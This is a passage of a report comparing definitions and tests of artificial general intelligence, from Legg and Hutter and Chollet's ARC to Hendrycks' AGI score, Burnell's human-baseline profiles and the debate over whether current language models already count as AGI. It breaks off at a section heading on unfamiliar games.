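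Their complaint that nobody can measure universal intelligence is correct, as Legg and Hutter admit. No program can calculate *K*(μ) for every environment. The scores also depend on the computer language used to measure program length, so changing the language could reverse the ranking of two agents. A practical test would need a sample of environments and a substitute for *K*, perhaps one that also counts running time. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo had already built a test of this kind from letter puzzles. In one of the easier ones, the solver has to continue the series a, d, g, j.

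Legg and Hutter's definition of machine intelligence does not use humans as the standard for generality. They call the human brain "quite specialised" and wonder whether some learning programs might score nearly as well. So their definition, one of the best known, would still hold even if human intelligence were specialised rather than general.

### Learning more from less

Chollet regards skill as a product of intelligence, not as intelligence itself. With unlimited practice, or a programmer who builds in the answers, a system can become excellent at one game and remain useless at everything else. He therefore counts what a system needed in order to become skilled. For each task, his measure is roughly

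skill × difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Chollet defines the difficulty of generalising as how far a system has to go beyond what worked in training. He expresses this difficulty, prior knowledge and experience each as a share of the information in a solution. He then averages over a stated range of tasks, giving more weight to the more valuable ones.

Suppose two people learn a card game to the same standard. Both start with prior knowledge of 0.2, but one needs experience of 0.2 and the other 0.6, for totals of 0.4 and 0.8. The first person therefore scores twice as high on this task. A program with the winning strategy built in would score close to zero because it would have almost nothing left to work out.

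Chollet also designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles. Each puzzle shows usually about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only very basic knowledge, such as counting and the fact that objects persist. Chollet kept 200 of the original 1,000 secret so that nobody could prepare for them.

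Goldfeder and colleagues admire this approach and say that their own definition is closest to it. They object that Chollet takes the human range of tasks as his scope and calls it general while admitting that it is general only in a limited sense, which they think is a contradiction in terms. But a general practitioner does not treat every illness, and people don't consider that title a contradiction. Chollet also states his scope openly and says that generality is a matter of degree.

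His formula has another weakness, which they do not mention. Like Legg and Hutter's, it depends on the lengths of the shortest possible programs, which no general method can calculate, so it should also fail the assessability test. ARC is practical because scoring it only requires counting correct answers.

### Levels of AGI and economic work

Morris and colleagues rate performance and breadth separately. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises the four performance levels above "Emerging". A "Competent" system matches the median skilled adult on most tasks, an "Expert" system the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, which defeated the best human players of the board game Go, is a narrow system at the Virtuoso level. A general system has to handle a wide range of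 non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

Goldfeder and colleagues consider this infeasible because it requires direct performance on so many tasks. But the range of tasks is finite, and for each one, some person with a finite brain already performs well enough to set the standard. Whether one machine could do them all is an engineering question that need not be settled to define the term. The scheme also accounts for adaptation, since it requires the ability to learn.

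According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have a better objection, that Morris and colleagues classify every system as either narrow or general, however many tasks it can do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five degrees of breadth instead.

OpenAI's Charter definition is harder to apply. Goldfeder and colleagues object that the list of tasks would keep growing, since people invent new kinds of work. This is a problem, though fixing the list at a particular date could reduce it. Aguilera Briones mentions that forecasters often use such a threshold, such as the ability to automate more than 90% of the jobs that existed in 2025. Somebody would still have to decide how good the work must be, how much supervision is allowed and how much it may cost. Aguilera Briones concludes that the definition is measurable in principle, but that the measurement would be enormous and contested.

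### Does "general" have to mean universal?

Together, the tests for feasibility and consistency rule out every possible definition of AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues reject a definition that covers every computable task because no finite system could meet it, and they reject one that covers fewer tasks because it is not truly general. Their argument is against the word "general", so the details of Chollet's formula or OpenAI's Charter hardly matter.

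If "general" means universal, the charge of inconsistency is correct. Anyone who claims that a system can learn every computable task, and cites humans as proof, is mistaken. Neither Chollet nor Morris and colleagues claim this. If generality comes in degrees, people can be more general than a chess program and less general than some future machine, and AGI can mean a system at or above a stated degree. If "general" is shorthand for the human range, the term is a little flattering to humans but still describes something definite.

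Goldfeder and colleagues ask only for generality "in a meaningful way". They accept that people have a wide range of abilities, and it is unclear why that does not qualify. They do not say how wide the range must be, though their argument requires it.

They still think the name matters, because researchers who believe that people are general may settle for imitating people and neglect useful tasks that no human can do. This worry is reasonable for some goals, but it applies less to definitions based on results, because a machine can do a job as well as a person without working in the same way. The worry is also a reason to add tasks to the list, which researchers could do without changing the name.

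Renaming the target does not by itself change any prediction. If a forecaster expects a machine to be able to do nine-tenths of 2025 jobs by 2035, the evidence for and against her forecast is the same whatever she calls the machine. Changing the target can change the predicted date, because machines could meet the old and new definitions years apart. For example, a machine that could learn any job in a week, but had not yet learned one, would meet a definition based on learning but not the Charter's.

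The choice of definition also matters because companies and governments may attach money or legal duties to the arrival of AGI. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on performance alone, but not under those based on levels of capability, human test profiles or efficient learning. Economic definitions gave no clear answer without evidence that machines had replaced workers. A contract's definition of AGI could therefore decide who gets paid, even when everyone agrees about what the machine can do.

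### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). They define it at the start of their paper as intelligence that can learn to exceed people at anything important they do, and that can fill gaps where people cannot perform. Later they define it as a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. These are different targets, because the second includes unimportant tasks that humans can do.

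The later version is strictly impossible, because a careful person can play noughts and crosses perfectly and no machine can learn to play it better. Changing "exceed" to "match or exceed" would fix this. Goldfeder and colleagues think SAI is feasible because a system only has to be able to learn each task, not master them all at once. This is an advantage, but the learning method still has to suit a very wide range of tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave out useless tasks, so that SAI does not have to cover every computable one. Morris and colleagues could defend their definition in the same way.

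SAI passes the consistency test because it is not defined as general. Even so, a system that could learn to beat people at everything important would be more general than any person, and after enough training it would meet the Charter's definition of AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues also criticise Chollet for measuring AI against human intelligence. They allow human performance as a reference point early on, but judging whether a system is superhuman requires comparing it with humans.

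SAI has the most trouble with the assessability test because Goldfeder and colleagues do not define importance or usefulness. They suggest economic value or social agreement as possible measures but leave the choice to others, saying it makes little difference to their argument. But the choice could determine whether a system qualifies. A measure based on wages would give no weight to comforting a frightened child, which parents do unpaid, while most people would rank that skill well above writing advertisements. Chollet's formula also needs someone to assign values to tasks, but he includes this step explicitly in the calculation.

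Goldfeder and colleagues propose to measure SAI by how quickly a system learns, but they don't define "quickly." Suppose one program learns a game from 100 matches in ten hours, and another learns it from a million simulated matches in one hour. The second takes less time, but the first needs far less experience. Chollet would prefer the first program. Goldfeder and colleagues might prefer the second, since they praise systems that improve through large-scale simulation.

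Which agent wins can also depend on when the test ends. In an example from Legg and Hutter, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 points per round. Another spends 80 rounds exploring, averaging 0.2 points per round, and then earns 1 point per round. After 100 rounds the first agent has about 90 points and the second has 36. The second catches up after 640 rounds and leads from then on.

Prior knowledge also makes learning speed hard to measure, because a system that has already seen a task may appear to learn it instantly. A fair test therefore needs unfamiliar tasks and some account of what the system knew beforehand. Goldfeder and colleagues dismiss testing individual skills as endless because the space of possible skills is effectively unbounded, but testing how fast a system learns new skills would have the same problem, since someone must choose which tasks to include.

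### Would specialised systems win?

Goldfeder and colleagues' most important prediction is that specialised systems will outperform broad ones, whatever the target is called. For example, they think protein folding and laundry folding are jobs for two different AIs. An organism that can live in many environments rarely has the ideal traits for any one of them, and they think similar trade-offs apply to companies and AI. Training a model on unrelated tasks can make it worse at each. Planning can also become impossibly slow in the worst case, and a specialist can avoid many hard cases by handling a narrower range of situations.

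Their best example is AlphaFold, which DeepMind designed to predict the shapes of proteins and which was far more accurate than earlier methods. Yet its successor is evidence that breadth can help. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson et al., 2024) describes a version that also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs, and that beat several programs built for particular parts of that work. These tasks share a lot of chemistry, so the result does not show that learning an unrelated task, such as folding laundry, would also help.

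Broad language models have also beaten specialists. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4, a general-purpose model, on medical questions, using carefully designed prompts but no extra medical training. It achieved the best results to date on all nine sets of questions, and on one set based on medical licensing exams it made 27% fewer errors than the best specialist model.

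*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) reports a similar result for programming. OpenAI researchers gave one system hand-made strategies for a 2024 international programming contest for school students, and it finished around the middle of the field. A later model without those strategies did well enough on the same problems to earn a gold medal.

Goldfeder and colleagues can accept the programming result, because they agree that methods that make good use of computing power tend to beat hand-built expertise. The medical result is harder for them to accept, since the losing models had extra training in medicine, the kind of focus they recommend. But their argument is strongest when systems have equal resources, and in neither comparison did they. A laboratory that spent as much on a medical model as on a general one might well get better answers about medicine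 from the medical model.

In practice, resources are seldom equal. A company can spread the cost of a broad model over millions of customers with different needs, but it has to recover the cost of a specialist model from customers in one field. Competition can therefore favour broad models, although Goldfeder and colleagues expect it to favour specialists.

They also argue that many broad models are specialised inside, because they send different inputs to different sets of parameters. That may explain how the models work, but it makes the prediction that specialised models will beat broad ones hard to test, because a broad model's success can also be counted as a success for specialisation. A system that a customer uses for both tax advice and translation is broad, even if it uses different parameters for each task.

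Chollet's distinction between a learner and the skills it produces resolves some of the disagreement. A single broad learner could produce one program for proteins and another for laundry. SAI seems to need such a learner. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) proposes another compromise, in which a system becomes expert in some areas while keeping its broad abilities.

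### Keeping, dropping or splitting the term

Burnell and colleagues keep the term AGI and state its scope. They list ten mental faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and propose testing each against a stated human baseline. They do not assume that the list covers all possible intelligence, and they expect machines to have abilities that people lack. A reader can dispute the list and still know what the term means, which would answer most of Goldfeder and colleagues' points about consistency.

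*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) takes the opposite approach and proposes giving up AGI as the field's common goal. The definitions it collects help explain why. One requires flexibility and reliability comparable to a human's, and another requires better performance than the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. Two laboratories could both aim for AGI and be trying to build very different things. Dropping the term would force them to be more specific, although people would still need a way to talk about machines that can do most of what humans do.

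The most useful proposal for forecasting is to define cognitive ability and economic effect separately. Burnell and colleagues say that tests of mental faculties can help explain why a system fails, while tests on real work are better for predicting its economic impact. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that a general technology transforms society only if it also keeps improving, spreads through the economy and leads to further inventions. A machine could match people on all ten faculties and still cost more to run than hiring an accountant. A cheap program that only translates could put many translators out of work long before any machine matches people on all ten.

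## Which human would a machine have to match?

Anyone who says that AI has reached the human level is comparing it with somebody, often without saying whom. A machine could do an accountant's job perfectly and still be hopeless at a translator's, as most accountants would be. Aguilera Briones points out that "better than the average human" at cognitive tasks doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or how much effort and outside help each side may use.

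A machine could be compared with a typical adult, who reads well, manages a household and has forgotten most of the chemistry she learned at school. It could be compared with the best specialist in each field, and would then have to match Magnus Carlsen at chess and a leading surgeon at surgery. Or it could be compared with humanity as a whole, which designed the Boeing 747, a job too big for any one engineer.

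No individual has ever been the best specialist in every field, and none could do what humanity does together. Magnus Carlsen excels at chess but would fail a test of surgery. Goldfeder and colleagues' Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence comes close to the standard of matching the best specialist in every field, since it must be able to learn to beat people at anything important. Even a machine that beat every specialist separately might not be able to design an airliner, which takes thousands of people several years, though thousands of copies of the machine might be able to.

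### A well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least equals a single well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". The paper explicitly rejects the combined knowledge and skills of all well-educated adults as the standard. It uses a separate term, Replacement AI, for systems that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical work.

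Hendrycks and colleagues turned this definition into a test using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which has shaped most major IQ tests since the late 1990s. The model combines Cattell and Horn's work on fluid and crystallized intelligence with John Carroll's later analysis of many test results. It has three levels, with the g factor at the top, broad abilities in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities, such as visually scanning a maze, at the bottom. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a standard version lists 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. They drew up ten domains from the rest and gave each 10% of the total.

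| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in geometry | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities that meets several conditions | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Pick out the nonsense words in a short list and put them in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
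| Storing long-term memories | Summarise a story heard yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List uses for a pencil, without inventing facts when asked about history | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy out as much text as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
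| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 gained most of its extra points from mathematics, reasoning, and handling images and sound. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories because they did not retain what they learned from one session to the next. Users can compensate by giving a model a very long document to work from, but Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as using one ability to hide the lack of another, and they expect this workaround to fail on tasks that last for weeks.

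These scores are old. The Hendrycks and colleagues project page lists no later models, and nobody else seems to have published scores for any, so we do not yet know how the systems of late 2026 would do on the test. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, who helped write the definition, gave a 50% chance that some public model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He and Hiscott thought that only long-term memory needed a breakthrough. Khoja later added that newer models had made him more confident in his forecast.

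The well-educated adult in the definition is also more capable than the phrase suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the test, not just someone with a degree. Their sample questions cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the way ancient sculptors posed their figures. A chemistry graduate could easily get the first right and miss the other two.

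The definition came without results from people who had taken the whole test, so nobody knows what an ordinary graduate would score. The human results that exist for parts of it are well short of perfect. On one set of spatial puzzles that Khoja and Hiscott use to illustrate visual reasoning, people averaged 88.9% and GPT-5 scored 70.8%. A machine could therefore match most graduates and still have an AGI score below 100%.

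The total also depends on how finely the abilities are divided. The older list of 16 counts storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two, which gives long-term memory a fifth of the marks. Merging the two and weighting the resulting nine domains equally would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 61%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable and recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

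### Should strengths make up for weaknesses?

Adding up marks lets a system make up for a weakness in one domain with strength in another. A machine with full marks in nine domains and no long-term memory would score 90%, although it would forget every colleague it met. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a formula that counts weak domains more heavily:

*M*ₚ = [(*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*)/10]^(1/*p*)

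*s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the domain scores, and *p* controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean. Both are lower than the ordinary average when the scores are uneven. For two domains with scores of 80% and 20%, these are 50%, 40% and 32%, while for two scores of 50% all three are 50%. Fourati's final measure is the average of *M*ₚ over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

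| | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −0.5 | *p* = −1 | Final measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

(Fourati starts from 58% for GPT-5, one point more than the published total.)

Much of this seemingly severe correction comes from how the formula handles zeros. When *p* is 0 or less, a single zero would make the whole result zero, so Fourati replaces it with one millionth, on a scale where a perfect score is 1. If GPT-5 had scored 1% for storing memories, which would be hardly more useful than no memory at all, its final measure would have been about 36% rather than 24%, by the author's own calculation.

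The same thing happens within a single domain. GPT-5 scored zero on working out a hidden sorting rule from feedback, a task that carries a tenth of the marks for reasoning. When Fourati combined the parts of that domain with a weighted geometric mean, GPT-5's reasoning score fell from 70% to 19%.

People would get strange results too. Suppose a deaf historian scores zero for auditory processing and full marks in the other nine domains. Her AGI score would be 90%, but Fourati's measure would give her about 38%, and few people would accept that this describes her intelligence. Fourati is right that some weaknesses are crippling, and the inability to form new memories is surely one of them. But some weaknesses are much worse than others, and neither formula can reflect this because both treat all ten domains alike.

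Fourati supports the stricter measure by comparing GPT-5's scores with its results on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of Chollet's grid puzzles. Two versions of the model solved about 18% and 10% of the puzzles, which is closer to its 24% on the stricter measure than to 58%. This could easily be a coincidence, because the ARC-AGI-2 results are shares of puzzles solved, while the 24% combines ten domains, most of which have little to do with puzzles.

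### A sample of real people

Burnell and colleagues complain that earlier tests of progress towards AGI "lack robust comparisons to human performance". In March 2026 they proposed giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a large sample of people, then working out what percentage of the sample each system beats. Their proposal has no fixed mark that counts as 100%.

They would do this separately for ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these. They also want to measure speed, which is not on the list because it depends partly on hardware.

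The tasks would be secret so that no system could train on them, and an independent group would check the results. People and machines would get the same instructions and the same tools, but choosing those tools would be difficult. A system with internet access can look up the date of a battle, so the test would no longer measure memory. Taking away the system's usual tools would mean testing something other than the system people use.

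Burnell and colleagues would use a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because they want to know how systems will perform in real work, which depends on skills people usually develop at school. This excludes many of the world's adults and so raises the standard somewhat. The standard is still much closer to a typical adult than Hendrycks and colleagues' master of ten domains.

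No real system has a complete profile of this kind yet. Burnell and colleagues show hypothetical profiles, and they report large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. But a related study, *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of what a profile might look like. Six models, mostly from 2024, took parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard IQ test. Clinical psychologists marked the answers and compared them with the results for people.

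Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored in the 99.9th percentile in verbal comprehension but only the 10th in perceptual reasoning, which includes completing visual patterns and spotting what is missing from a picture. The other five models scored below the 1st percentile in perceptual reasoning, though several got the highest possible score in working memory. In a person, scores this uneven would probably indicate a neurological problem.

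These models are out of date, and Galatzer-Levy and colleagues did not give newer ones the Wechsler test. Instead, they built a harder test, with sequences of up to 1,600 items, while the Wechsler test stops at eight or nine. On the new test, Gemini 3.1 Pro's odds of a correct answer were more than 50 times those of Gemini 1.5 Flash. The improvement was smaller for noticing missing parts of pictures than for most other tasks. But the researchers scaled the test to the performance of models, not people, so it cannot show how many people the newer models would beat.

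### How many people would pass?

Burnell and colleagues describe a possible system that scores above the human median in all ten faculties. The following calculation, made for this report, suggests that very few people would fit that description, although it sounds like someone slightly better than average.

By definition, half of people are above the median in any one faculty. If the ten faculties were independent, the share of people above the median in all of them would be (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024 (about 0.1%).

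But people who are good at one kind of mental test tend to be good at others. Suppose that scores in each faculty follow a bell curve and that every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5. We can build such scores by giving each person 11 random numbers, all from the same bell curve centred on zero. One number, *G*, is general, and the other ten, *S*₁ to *S*₁₀, are each specific to one faculty. A person's score in a faculty is *G* plus the specific number for that faculty. Half of the variation in each score then comes from *G*, which all the scores share, so any two faculties correlate at 0.5.

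The median score is zero, so a person is above the median in all ten faculties if *G* + *S* is positive for every *S*, which happens when −*G* is lower than all ten values of *S*. A bell curve centred on zero is symmetrical, so −*G* is equivalent to another draw from the same curve. That makes 11 independent draws, each equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance that −*G* is the lowest is 1/11, or about 9%.

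Other correlations give different answers, but the share remains small unless the abilities are almost the same thing.

| Correlation between each pair of faculties | Share of people above the median in all ten |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 9% |
| 0.7 | 17% |
| 1 | 50% |

Most people would therefore fail a test that many would describe as human level. The share who pass also depends on how many faculties are on the list, even if people's abilities stay the same. With a correlation of 0.5 and *k* faculties, the share is 1/(*k* + 1), so dividing the mind into 16 abilities instead of ten would reduce it to about 6%.

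Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median in all ten faculties would match "the cognitive capabilities of at least 50% of the human sample". This is true of each faculty separately, but the half it matches differs from one faculty to the next. If the faculties had correlations of 0.5 with each other, a system exactly at the median in every faculty would match or beat only 9% of people in all ten. Another 9% would beat it in all ten, and the remaining 82% would be better than the system at some things and worse at others.

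They also say that a system at the 99th percentile in every faculty could match almost anyone in the sample in all of them. This is nearly right, since on the same assumptions it would match about 93% of people in all ten faculties. Only about one person in 100,000 would reach that level in all ten. The standard is then no longer a typical adult but something closer to the best specialist in each field.

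Real faculties do not all correlate equally, and some luck in short tests lowers the correlations between scores. The exact percentages matter less than the difference between being average overall and being at least average at everything. Half of people are above the median on a total score, which is the kind of score Hendrycks and colleagues report.

There are good reasons to hold a machine to a higher standard than a person. People with a poor sense of direction can avoid becoming taxi drivers, but a machine that is supposed to do every job needs the abilities that each job requires. But Burnell and colleagues go too far when they write that a system behind humans in even one faculty "cannot match the generality of human intelligence". If "behind" means below the median, about 91% of people are behind in at least one faculty and would fail the same test.

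### Has AGI already arrived?

Four researchers at the University of California San Diego think that machines have already passed a fair version of the test. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* that February, argued that current language models are AGI by reasonable standards. Erika Johnson, in the university's account of the argument, quotes Eddy Keming Chen's summary: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". (LLMs are large language models.)

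They argue that general intelligence requires competence in many areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with depth in each. In their view, it does not require perfection, because even experts make mistakes in their own fields, or universality, because no individual can do every cognitive task. It also does not require a human way of thinking or superhuman abilities.

Chen and colleagues then assess the evidence in three tiers, as Johnson reports. The lowest tier requires basic literacy and the ability to hold a conversation. In March 2025, other researchers at San Diego reported that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. Chen and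 colleagues think the best models have passed the first two tiers, and that it would be unfair to demand the third, which hardly anyone reaches.

This is a good reply to critics who ask a machine to do things that no individual can do, but it is less clear which individual Chen and colleagues have in mind. Readers quote several of the article's answers to objections below Daily Nous' summary of it, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Chen and colleagues answer the objection that language models have no bodies by pointing out that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They compare the models' tendency to make things up to people's false memories. They, in response to the objection that models learn slowly, say that a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who needed one year.

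Each of these comparisons is reasonable alone, but each is with a different person. A machine can share each of its failings with someone and still have a combination that nobody has. In the discussion on Daily Nous, David Duffy thinks of language models as having something like several neurological disorders, including the memory loss of Korsakoff's syndrome, and he does not believe that such disorders stop a person from being generally intelligent. That seems right about people, but it means giving up the typical adult as the standard, since typical adults do not have such memory loss.

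In the same discussion, Daniel Story objects that the definition changes during the argument. Chen and colleagues start from a system that can do nearly every cognitive task people can. When critics point out that some of these tasks involve moving a body, Chen and colleagues call the objection biased towards humans, even though a definition based on human tasks is already biased towards humans. They could fix this by stating which tasks count, as Hendrycks and colleagues did when they left out motor skills, but critics could then dispute the list.

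The most detailed reply is *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, which expands on their response in *Nature*. They argue that success on tests is poor evidence of general ability, because developers train models on the tests or on similar material, and the models then do worse when conditions change slightly. They describe an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdict, but they differed in a way that a test recording only verdicts would have missed. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers.

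This is the strongest part of their case, because someone who relies on a system needs to know when it is unsure. Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a report that only a minority of firms have seen worthwhile returns. But firms can be slow to use a capable worker, human or artificial, and Johnson reports that Chen and colleagues regard profitability as a possible result of general intelligence rather than part of it.

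Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse others of weakening the original meaning of AGI, which they take to be flexible ability under new conditions. But Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997 for machines that could replace people in industrial and military work, which is closer to the economic definitions that Quattrociocchi and colleagues dislike. Gary Marcus is also one of the many co-authors of *A Definition of AGI*, which puts GPT-5 a little over halfway to AGI.

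Others object to inferring intelligence from behaviour at all. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that intelligence is the only explanation we have for people's intelligent behaviour, whereas engineers know that language models work by predicting the next piece of text. In his view, this explains the models' behaviour without intelligence. But by that reasoning, a complete account of how neurons produce human behaviour would show that people aren't intelligent either. Knowing what a model was trained to predict also doesn't explain how it solves a particular problem. Leon Bergen, one of the four San Diego researchers, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building these systems.

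Tim Maudlin makes a more careful version of the point on Daily Nous. In principle, an enormous table listing a reply to every possible message could pass any typed test, and nobody would call the table intelligent. Good answers alone therefore don't prove intelligence, and it is sensible to consider what produced them. He compares this to judging fruit in a shop by its appearance, which we would stop doing if we knew that many people had been making convincing imitations. This is a strong objection to inferring that a machine is intelligent from its test results, but it doesn't affect the narrower claim that the machine has reached the human level on a stated set of tasks.

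*Turing cycles* (2026), a short blog reply, objects to the headline's question. It describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer can be yes in one sense and no in another. The Wechsler test profiles illustrate this well, since the same model did better than nearly everyone on one ability and worse than nearly everyone on another.

Chen and colleagues mention the possibility that even people lack general intelligence. In a passage that Kenny Easwaran quotes on Daily Nous, they call this view "coherent and philosophically interesting" but set it aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI. They assume that people have general intelligence and think that Turing would have agreed. Turing had a precise idea of a universal computing machine, but Easwaran doubts that he would have applied the same idea to intelligence, a word that hardly appears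 in his famous paper after the title.

Chen's summary credits language models with general intelligence only to the extent that individual people have it. If LeCun is right that people are specialists, a machine that matched them in every respect would be a specialist too. Chen and colleagues, who set LeCun's view aside, would then have to give up the word "general", but they could still claim that the machine had reached the level of an individual human, provided they said which one.

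## Do current AI systems depend on stored knowledge more than people do?

People who doubt that machines have reached human level often say that language models have crystallized knowledge, while people have fluid intelligence. On this view, a model does well because it has read nearly everything, while a person can work things out without having read much. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a yearly contest built around Chollet's grid puzzles, links how well AI systems reason about a subject to how much of it their training covered.

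People also depend on stored knowledge. Neurologists do poorly on heart cases, and the explorers Burke and Wills could not work out how to make nardoo, a wild fern, safe to eat. People also reason much better about things they know. At most, current AI systems rely on stored knowledge more heavily than people do and cope worse without it.

### What a model keeps from its training

Engineers train a language model by having it repeatedly predict the next piece of text and adjusting its parameters to make better predictions more likely. When training ends, those parameters hold everything the model has learned, but not as a list of facts that anyone could read.

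Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe findings that models store some passages word for word and also form "features", patterns of internal activity that respond to one thing in many forms. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in photographs and in descriptions in several languages. When researchers fixed this feature's activity at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude replied that it was the bridge.

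Sometimes a network replaces memorised answers with a general method. Suppose a small network is trained to add on a clock with 97 hours. There are 9,409 possible sums, and memorising some of them does not help with the rest. But if training continues long enough, the network may suddenly start getting sums right that it was not trained on, usually while becoming simpler inside. This effect is known as grokking. Beckmann and Queloz stress that general methods exist alongside memorised material, so a model may answer some questions by applying a rule and others from memory.

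The parameters normally stay fixed when someone uses the model. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps and reads them back as it goes, which lets it reach answers it could not give immediately. This suggests treating a model's performance with almost no time to think as its crystallized ability, and any improvement from more thinking as its fluid ability.

### How AlphaGo turned search into skill

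The split between stored knowledge and search is easy to see in AlphaGo because its engineers built the parts separately. A policy network learned from expert human games to suggest good moves without searching ahead, and a second network estimated who was winning. A tree search then explored sequences of suggested moves and likely replies, mostly along the promising lines.

The results of the search can become stored skill. Suppose the policy network gives an odd-looking move a 10% chance of being best, but after thousands of trial continuations the search puts it at 60%. Engineers can then adjust the network towards 60%. When a similar position comes up again, the network gives the move a higher probability right away, and the search can look further ahead in the same amount of time.

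AlphaGo Zero, a later version, trained through this loop without any human games. DeepMind rated it at 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, on a scale like the one used for chess players. Without search, it was therefore almost as strong as the version that beat the European champion in 2015, which needed search to reach its rating of 3,144.

Cattell thought that people also turn fluid ability into crystallized ability, and a chess master's stock of patterns must come partly from positions the master once had to work out. Developers now do something similar with language models. A model tries a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful reasoning more likely. *An Evolutionary Epistemology of Post-Training* compares this to evolution by variation and selection, and argues that it can produce new knowledge, not just rearranged training text. But the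 method needs a reliable way to check answers, and a therapist's advice is much harder to check than the result of a Go game.

### The case that models are mostly crystallized

Some people who write about the future of AI accept that language models can reason but think their ability is still mostly crystallized. They point to how uneven it is. Models got excellent marks in university entrance exams but remained mediocre at many other tasks. A person with those marks is usually good at most other things, and a few years ago it was natural to expect the same of a machine.

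If this view is right, progress should be fastest where companies can produce practice material cheaply and check it automatically, as in programming, mathematics and digital games. It should be slow in fields such as psychotherapy, where most sessions go unrecorded for privacy reasons. Larger models would not fill these gaps. Models that handle short, well-defined research tasks would struggle with long, open-ended ones, and they would do badly at unfamiliar games, especially those in which their usual approach leads to mistakes.

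Results on standard tests of fluid ability are mixed. The best known test, Raven's matrices, shows a grid of patterns with one missing. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* gave ten models the usual picture version and another made of letters and symbols. Nine volunteers averaged 43% on the multiple-choice symbol version, and GPT-5 got 54%. People average 81% on the picture version, but the models generally did worse with pictures than with text. GPT-5 also scored 0.63 out of 1 on a search for tokens hidden in boxes when it had only pictures, and 0.99 when it had a written description as well.

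The models therefore reasoned well in the form they had practised most and less well in another. People showed the same pattern and found the symbols much harder than the pictures. The human samples were tiny, and the models are now old.

### Unfamiliar games

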